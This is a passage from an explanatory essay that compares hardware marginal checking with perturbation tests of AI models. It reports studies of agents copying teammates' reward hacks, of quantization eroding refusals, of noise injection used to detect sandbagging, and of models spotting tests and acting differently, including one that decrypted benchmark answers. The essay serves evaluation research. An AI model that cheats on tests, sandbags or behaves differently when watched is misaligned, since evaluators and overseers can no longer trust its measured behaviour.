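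A flawed test can also make a good agent look unreliable. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the customer-service collection's original 50 tasks. An agent that solved one of these tasks correctly and was confident of its answer counted as overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, the agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns more generally that the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the method of judging can change how agents rank and which one a company decides to use.

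A company that runs an agent could test directly whether failures under disturbed input predict failures in use. It could give the agent each request a second time in different words, record whether the two results agree, and use the first result as usual. After some months, it could compare how often requests with matching and differing results had led to a complaint or a correction. Staff could not act on the disagreements during the trial, which a company could accept for restaurant bookings but hardly for bank transfers.

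### One agent and a team

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether an agent that behaves well alone also behaves well among others. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, each a running copy of one of a few models.

The agents had to write code for problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce whatever the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same weights throughout, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also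 cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

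Vaid argues that tests of isolated agents miss this kind of failure and that evaluators should let agents see one another's graded work. The results support the recommendation more firmly than the claim about isolated agents. Even with an empty record, a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated. A test of one agent could have found much of the problem if it had included that sentence. Testers can also show a single agent a made-up record, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

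It is hard to know what a test should include, and Whirlwind's engineers had the same difficulty when they tested their new flip-flops on the bench. Agents in a team write messages to each other as they work, so nobody can list those messages beforehand. Small differences mattered in these experiments. On the second problem given to the networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It may still not be the safe choice for a team, because Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so they do not show how often a first cheat would arise or spread in other work.

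### Finding defects without ranking models

Defenders of perturbation tests can reply that a test can be worth running even if it doesn't rank models correctly. Taori and colleagues agree, and did not want their results used to argue for abandoning artificial tests, since adversarial examples, for instance, are a security problem whether or not they predict anything else.

The reply is strongest where the disturbed input could turn up in use. Whirlwind's circuits ran 12 volts below normal only during tests, so a failure there mattered only as a sign of failures to come. But a customer may well write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and an agent that mishandles the first wording has a defect that some customer will meet. The developer can fix that defect without knowing how well the test predicts other failures. The reply is weaker for a picture rebuilt from tiny tiles, which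 users are unlikely to send.

Such tests also take little work, because a program can add fog to a picture that somebody has already labelled. For a real test, people have to photograph scenes in fog and label the pictures. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend artificial corruptions largely for this reason.

Corrupted inputs can also help repair a model. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 31,000 questions about videos with the same artificial corruptions that had given misleading results for Gemma and Cosmos. Its accuracy on the real driving videos rose from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent, with gains in all four conditions. Some of this improvement may have come from practice at the type of question, because the model used for comparison had had none.

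Too much of this training made the model less accurate on real videos. At a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, lengthening the training from half a pass through the questions to two passes raised accuracy on artificial corruptions from 85.7 to 87.4 per cent, but accuracy on real videos fell from 77.8 to 75.0 per cent. A developer who used only the artificial test would have thought the model was improving.

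The number of defects a test finds is also a poor guide to which to fix first. He and colleagues asked an AI model to rate how much each question mattered for safe driving, on a scale from 0 to 100. The easiest questions averaged 73 and the hardest 52. In one rainy scene, 90 per cent of the models miscounted the vehicles waiting on the left of a junction, a question rated 38. More of them answered correctly when asked whether their own car had stopped for a red light, which matters far more to the driver. Kimi K3 was the best openly available model overall, but it scored nearly three points lower on the easiest questions than the runner-up, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

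## What does disturbing a model's weights show?

A model's weights stay fixed in use, apart from rare bit flips and the drift of analog memory, but there are two reasons to test a model with altered weights. First, somebody may change the weights before people use the model, and a tester can try that change in advance. Second, altered weights may reveal an ability that the model doesn't show in ordinary tests. In the second case, nobody plans to use the altered version, just as nobody planned to run Whirlwind at reduced voltage.

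### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so a model fits on a laptop or phone. One common 4-bit format divides the weights into groups of 64 and allows each group 16 evenly spaced values. If a group's weights run from −0.08 to 0.07, the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. Each group also stores its spacing and starting point as two 16-bit numbers, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

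People who make such copies usually check that the text is still good and assume that the model still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 45 quantized versions of six small language models. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell 68. Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 versions in AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats. None of the six versions in another format, Q4_K_M, had this problem. No quality score could stand in for a safety test, because the correlation between any quality measure and any safety measure was positive in some models and negative in others.

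Quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) studied three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), down from 45.0 per cent before quantization. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to produce harmful content, but only when Kaya started its reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. According to an AI judge, it then continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

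To check general ability, Kaya measured the probability that each 4-bit version assigned to the original's replies to harmless prompts. The typical probability per token fell by about 4 per cent for Llama and 13 per cent for the other two, so Llama lost the least ability by this measure but had the largest change in refusals. Single replies were also a poor guide to the overall rate of harmful replies. Rounding to 8 bits left that rate practically unchanged but altered the judge's verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts.

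Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. For each model with a shift, the study compared the real rounding errors with the same errors reversed in sign, and with six sets of random or shuffled errors of equal size. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks complied with |
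|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error. Single random errors changed Llama's result by −7.3 to +6.5 points. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for quantization error in a test, even if its size is exactly right, and a developer has to test the actual file that people will use.

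Scaling the real error up and down works more like a voltage excursion. The change in behaviour was nearly proportional to the size of the error, from minus one to two times its normal size. At half the normal size, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, although the probability it gave to the original's replies had fallen by only half a per cent. A tester could double the error to make a small shift easier to see, but doubling also reduced the models' general ability far more, so some of the changes might never occur in the real version.

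These results help explain why audits reach different conclusions. In Kadadekar's tests, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's, a GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts 5 percentage points less often. The prompts and software differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but auditing one file doesn't establish how another with the same label will behave. Both studies found little change in refusals with Q4_K_M, but neither provides a way to predict which other versions will be safe.

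### Removing weights and training further

Pruning sets some weights to zero to make a model smaller or faster. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), an early warning about pruning's effect on safety, reported that about 3 per cent of a chat model's weights were critical to refusal. Removing them disabled the refusals and left general ability largely intact. The researchers had searched for those weights, so the result does not show how often ordinary pruning removes them. But a pruning method that protects only general ability could remove them without a visible drop in quality.

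*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers copied weights from models trained to refuse into versions without that training. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The most effective single block of layers was always in the middle of the network.

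Further training also changes the weights, as when a company adapts a finished model to its own documents. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), even harmless training of this kind can weaken safety behaviour. Accuracy can also change after very little training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one worked programming example, and its score on a set of reasoning problems rose by about 10 points. When they trained models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero and accuracy on most other tasks dropped. When a new amplifier upset a register, Whirlwind's engineers found a similar reason to retest after repairs.

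### Adding noise to find hidden ability

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025; first posted December 2024) proposed detecting such models by adding noise to their weights. They reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is doing its best, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability.

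The tester asks the model a set of questions with known answers, adds a small random number to each weight, and asks the questions again. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The tester repeats this with fresh random numbers and larger values of σ, then plots the score against σ.

A simple calculation shows how the two curves can differ. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 80 per cent of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Let *k* be the share of its knowledge that survives the noise, and *s* the share of known answers that it still suppresses, guessing at random instead. Its score in per cent is

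25 + 60 × *k* × (1 − *s*).

For an honest model *s* is zero. With some invented values, the scores are:

| Noise | *k* | *s* if sandbagging | Honest score | Sandbagging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 85% | 37% |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.70 | 82% | 42% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 59% |
| High | 0.30 | 0.10 | 43% | 41% |
| Extreme | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

Adding noise to the weights only lowers the honest score, but it raises the sandbagging score by more than half before lowering it. Even at its peak, the sandbagging score is well below what the model could do. That score would not have risen usefully if the noise had destroyed the model's knowledge as fast as it broke down the suppression.

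Real models vary a great deal. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried noise injection on four newer models that they had prompted to answer wrongly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The last column gives the score after the team's own training method, which learns small adjustments from correct answers, and it suggests how much ability the noise had failed to reveal:

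| Model | No noise | With noise, average of five trials | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% (± 2.8) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% (± 7.8) | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% (± 8.2) | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% (± 19.3) | 76.8% |

Noise would have exposed Qwen3-32B but not GPT-OSS-20B. For Llama-3.3-70B, the outcome depended heavily on which random numbers the tester drew. Showing Qwen3-32B five solved examples was an easier way to expose it, and raised its score to 73 per cent without changing the weights.

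These models underperformed because of an instruction, but researchers can also train a model to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt, which builds the underperformance into its weights. With noise added to their weights, two such Mistral models reached only about 16 per cent accuracy, whereas five solved examples brought them to 58 and 51 per cent. Roger (2025), in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, added noise to a model's internal signals instead of its weights. This clearly helped a model told to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler, but only when it had to answer at once. It helped a password-locked mathematics model little or not at all, and Roger called the results so far "lukewarm".

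### What false alarms cost

Taylor and colleagues tested noise injection on two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They measured improvement as each model's highest score with noise divided by its average score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. It was typically about 2 for models that had only been told to sandbag.

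A ratio slightly above 1 means little, because it compares the best of many runs with an average. If a model's score varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise makes no difference on average, the best of 20 runs will still score about 53.7. That gives a ratio of 1.07.

The tester must therefore choose a threshold above which to investigate. Suppose that a laboratory runs 100 tests, five of them on sandbagging models, and that the ratios follow normal distributions with the averages and spreads that Taylor and colleagues reported (0.116 with sandbagging and 0.076 without). Suppose also that missing a sandbagging model costs as much as 20 false alarms. Then the expected results are:

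| Rule | False alarms | Sandbagging found | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate nothing | 0 | 0 of 5 | 100 |
| Ratio above 1.20 | 2 | 0.9 of 5 | 84 |
| Ratio above 1.10 | 20 | 2.4 of 5 | 72 |
| Ratio above 1.05 | 42 | 3.2 of 5 | 77 |
| Investigate everything | 95 | 5 of 5 | 95 |

At the best of these thresholds, 1.10, the test still misses half the sandbagging models and raises eight false alarms for each one it catches. If a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, the laboratory would do better to investigate every model and skip the noise test. Investigations also take a lot of work. In the exercise that preceded this experiment, a team had 240 working hours to examine five models and still misjudged three. If the typical ratio were 2, as it is in models told to sandbag, a threshold of 1.3 would catch most cases with hardly any false alarms.

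Random changes to the weights can also genuinely improve a model that isn't sandbagging. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly altered copies of ordinary language models, kept the 50 that did best on sample problems and combined their answers by vote. With Qwen2.5-3B, the vote got 86.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right. Of that, 19 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12 from problems it had got wrong. Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation, because the method also improved OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public. Among the models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, helpful random changes were more common in larger models, so noise tests may raise more false alarms on them.

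Retesting on new questions removes many of the lucky results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search that tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models. The researchers retested the best 20 changes for each model on separate problems. On average, only a fifth of these still beat the original model, but 12 of the 18 models had at least one that did.

Taylor and colleagues found that the further a model had fallen below the score of the model it was made from, the higher its improvement ratio was (a correlation of 0.74). This was equally true when the model was given the password and was not sandbagging, so noise can indicate that a model is underperforming but not whether it is doing so deliberately. A developer who only wants to know what the model can do may not need to know whether the underperformance is deliberate. Training on a single correct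 example of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that task. One of them rose from 31 to 59 per cent on a set of hacking exercises. The same training also raised an honest model's score on science questions from 55 to 65 per cent, so it is an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but it gives a better estimate of ability whether or not the model is sandbagging.

### Which weights are at fault?

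Noise injection resembles marginal checking in that the tester varies an internal condition while running a test with known answers. A weak circuit failed when the voltage was changed, but a sandbagging model may improve when noise is added to its weights, so the warning sign is a higher score. A lower score reveals little, because enough noise makes every model fail.

Marginal checking also helped to locate the fault, since Whirlwind's operators varied one section at a time. Noise injection disturbs all the weights at once, so neither a rise nor a fall shows which weights are responsible. Disturbing one part of the network at a time may not identify them either, because the parts depend on one another. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying more blocks from a model trained to refuse into another model sometimes made the second model refuse less.

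Niyigaba and colleagues came closer to locating sandbagging. They recorded signals from attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on the same 400 questions under honest and sandbagging instructions. They then switched off the heads whose signals had lost the most connection with those of their usual group. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The researchers do not claim that these heads cause sandbagging. To use the method, a tester first needs to observe the same model in both conditions.

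Internal measurements have not identified the dangerous quantized models either. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety received 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both harmless and dangerous versions. In Kaya's study, rounding shifted the models' internal signals along a direction linked to refusal, even in some versions that refused as often as before.

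## How does a worn part differ from a brittle learned one?

When line 268's margin reached its danger point, Whirlwind's engineers replaced two tubes and the margin came back. A developer who finds that a language model complies with harmful requests has no equivalent part to replace, and the fault didn't develop through use. The main differences are as follows:

| | Worn tube | Brittle neural network |
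|---|---|---|
| Over time | Its margin shrinks | It responds the same way if the weights, input and arithmetic are the same |
| Other units | Most fail at different times | Every copy has the same fault |
| Repair | Replace the tube | Retrain the network, which may change other behaviour |
| During a test | It cannot recognise the test | Some models can, and may act differently |

### Random failures and systematic faults

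IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan (2018) objects that the first definition seems incomplete, since stray photons might change a bit in memory. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes random failures to wear and tear, and systematic faults to mistakes, such as those in specification and design.

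The distinction affects how engineers calculate risk. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standard's committee decided to include random failures in failure-rate calculations but not systematic ones, because it thought a change could permanently fix a systematic fault.

A fading cathode is a typical source of random failures. A network that misinterprets a certain phrase has a systematic fault, which recurs whenever somebody uses the phrase. The fault may still look random to the operator, because nobody knows when a customer will next use the phrase.

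Language models choose words partly at random, which complicates this, but their weights still determine how likely each answer is. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces occasional errors but makes frequent ones more frequent. If a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three tries is correct about 90 per cent of the time. If it answers correctly 30 per cent of the time, the majority is correct only 22 per cent of the time.

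The line between random and systematic failures is not perfectly clear for hardware either. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* questions whether failures during a part's useful life are really random. ENIAC's folded heater wires failed at unpredictable times, but a manufacturing change could have prevented most of those failures. Whirlwind had both design weaknesses, which were systematic faults, and many parts that wore out.

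### What is a second copy worth?

Suppose that a component fails once in 1,000 uses, and that an operator installs two and gets a wrong result only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of uses. If the components are two copies of the same network, receive the same input and always give the same answer to it, both fail once in 1,000 uses, and the second copy achieves nothing.

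Between these extremes, even a few shared failures matter a great deal. If a share *s* of each component's failures has a cause that makes both fail, and the rest are independent, then the chance that both fail is roughly

*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²,

where *p* is the failure rate of one component. With *p* at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail once in |
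|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 9,900 uses |
| 60% | 1,700 uses |
| All | 1,000 uses |

A common cause behind just 1 per cent of the failures removes nine-tenths of the benefit of the second component.

Everett's proposal to run three identical Whirlwinds in parallel would have worked well against worn tubes, because a tube would rarely fail at the same moment as its counterpart in another machine. It would not have helped against an error in the program that all three ran. Tube failures were not fully independent, though. A bad production batch could weaken many tubes at once, and so could switching the machine off, as the Air Force found with its UNIVAC.

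IEC 61508 limits the credit designers can claim for using redundancy against systematic faults. Each component has a rating for how well its makers have guarded against such faults. According to the chip maker Microchip, combining two components with the same rating can raise the combined rating by at most one level, and only if the components are sufficiently independent, for instance because they work in different ways. Designers cannot repeat the step to gain another level.

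### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying models from two companies may not provide that independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using published answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

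Models from the same company tended to give the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have been little better protected than with two copies of one.

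Random choice understates how often independent test-takers would choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If test-takers split 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three wrong options, two of them will agree 54 per cent of the time. Much of the 60 per cent could therefore come from tempting questions rather than anything the models have in common. The reason makes little difference to someone using a second model as a check, since an error goes unnoticed when both models give the same wrong answer. The 60 per cent also cannot be used directly in the formula for *s*, because the figures leave out how often both models are wrong at once.

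*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If the 15 had each been right 80 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their vote would have been right on 99.6 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

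Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error may not account for the whole difference.

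### No single part to replace

Replacing a tube normally affected one circuit. A new part could disturb a neighbouring circuit, as one of Whirlwind's new amplifiers did, but engineers could trace the stray signal along a wire. Retraining a network adjusts many weights that also affect other tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that a change in a model's weights "can change behavior anywhere". Kaplan cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to assert that AI should enslave humanity.

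Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked them about unrelated matters, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. The harmful advice made both models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. An average score over all the questions would have hidden the change, because it affected only some kinds of behaviour.

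One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning switched on, even a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, that version's behaviour had clearly changed, and the change grew steadily across versions as the share of harmful advice rose. A developer who repairs a model therefore has to retest behaviour that seems unrelated to the repair, in every setting that customers can choose.

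Developers can avoid retraining by filtering out the inputs that trigger a fault, adding an instruction, or going back to an earlier version. These measures resemble the magnets on Illiac's storage tubes, which steered the electron beam away from flaws that the engineers could not remove. An input filter works only for triggers that somebody has already found.

### Can the part tell that it is being tested?

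Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

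In an earlier benchmark, from 2025, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because scores depend on which records are chosen. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but the evidence suggests that many also notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Models that don't mention a test may still detect it.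 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, although this may partly reflect how test questions are worded.

A model that recognises a test can directly change the result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was asked to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking, and decrypted the answers.

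*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies of safety tests, where the evidence is more mixed. In one, researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to test awareness, and the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied between models. In another, adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or deleting them, had at most a small effect on its answers.

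In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Their results improved substantially when they were told what the test was for, and got substantially worse when they were told a false purpose. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

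A newer model did respond to the bare statement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to reveal a difference.

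Anthropic's figures suggest a similar trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in the company's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test shaped at least one choice in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. An AI judge made this assessment from internal readings. cheema objects that the company barely estimates how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the test results for it. Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

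Hardware can also behave differently under test, as two of ByteDance's faulty processors did when monitoring changed the timing of their work. Engineers can remove this effect by matching the test's timing to normal use, but with a model they also have to make the test look real.

### Do models really not drift?

A network with fixed weights gives the same scores for the same input if the hardware does the same arithmetic in the same order. Ageing chips and analog weights are exceptions. Users still complain that a model has got worse, and sometimes they are right, because somebody has changed the weights or other parts of the system have changed.

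A model's failure rate can change over time, most obviously because its inputs change. Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of tax questions and 1 per cent of all others. If tax questions make up 5 per cent of its work, it fails 1.95 per cent of the time. When the tax deadline approaches and their share rises to 30 per cent, it fails 6.7 per cent of the time. A chart of its failures would look much like that of a wearing part, but the failure rate would fall again after the deadline without any repair.

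Providers also replace models without changing their names. In 2023 people widely debated whether ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the models behind it. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2.

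GPT-4's score fell mostly because its way of answering changed. Half of the numbers were prime, so the June version scored about 50 per cent by calling almost every number composite. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually gave only the answer. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0. Another model improved over the same three months, which would also be unlikely if wear were the cause.

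The timing of such changes also suggests that updates caused them. *ChatLog* (2023) found that ChatGPT's scores shifted between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable in April and May. In the first shift, its score on one reading test fell from 58 to 48 per cent.

More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both using the same model name. In long conversations, it showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was reversed in October. The August figures came from the original benchmark rather than the researchers' own runs, so a difference in procedure could have contributed. But an older model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved much the same in both sets of tests, which makes that less likely.

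The software that runs a model can degrade its answers even if the weights don't change. In August and early September 2025, users complained about Claude's responses, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the bugs affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) records that one of the bugs also affected the much older Claude Opus 3.

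It happened again in 2026 for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding assistant in March and April. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction to write briefly reduced the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the underlying model service worked normally throughout.

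### The order of the sums

The smallest of these changes is the rounding effect that depends on how many requests a server processes together. The number of requests can change the order of the additions, which can affect the result. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

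Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending a large Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. The model always took the highest-scoring token, so in theory every answer should have been the same, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

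The laboratory then rewrote the calculations so that their order did not depend on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Fixing the order on one machine does not guarantee the same answer on another, because a different chip, driver or software library can also change the rounding (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

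Such differences can distort a test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems in 12 set-ups that differed only in chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. The model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in 16-bit bfloat16 arithmetic, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. A developer who moved this model to new chips and saw its score fall by nine points might well conclude that the model was faulty.

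The model's average ability had hardly changed, however. When the researchers let it choose words partly at random and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation between set-ups fell to 0.4 points. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The smaller deviation helps to reconcile that statement with the rounding results, because load can change an individual answer without making answers worse on average.

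An unchanged model's answers vary, so anyone looking for drift needs to know by how much. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same version. When Chen and colleagues repeated their questions to the same version, the answers disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. A similar rate of disagreement between this month's answers and last month's would not be evidence of an update.

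### The best case for the comparison

A neural network's weights do not wear out, but the network can still have a narrow margin, and a change in conditions can exceed it. Marginal checking and perturbation tests are both meant to find states close to a threshold before something pushes them across.

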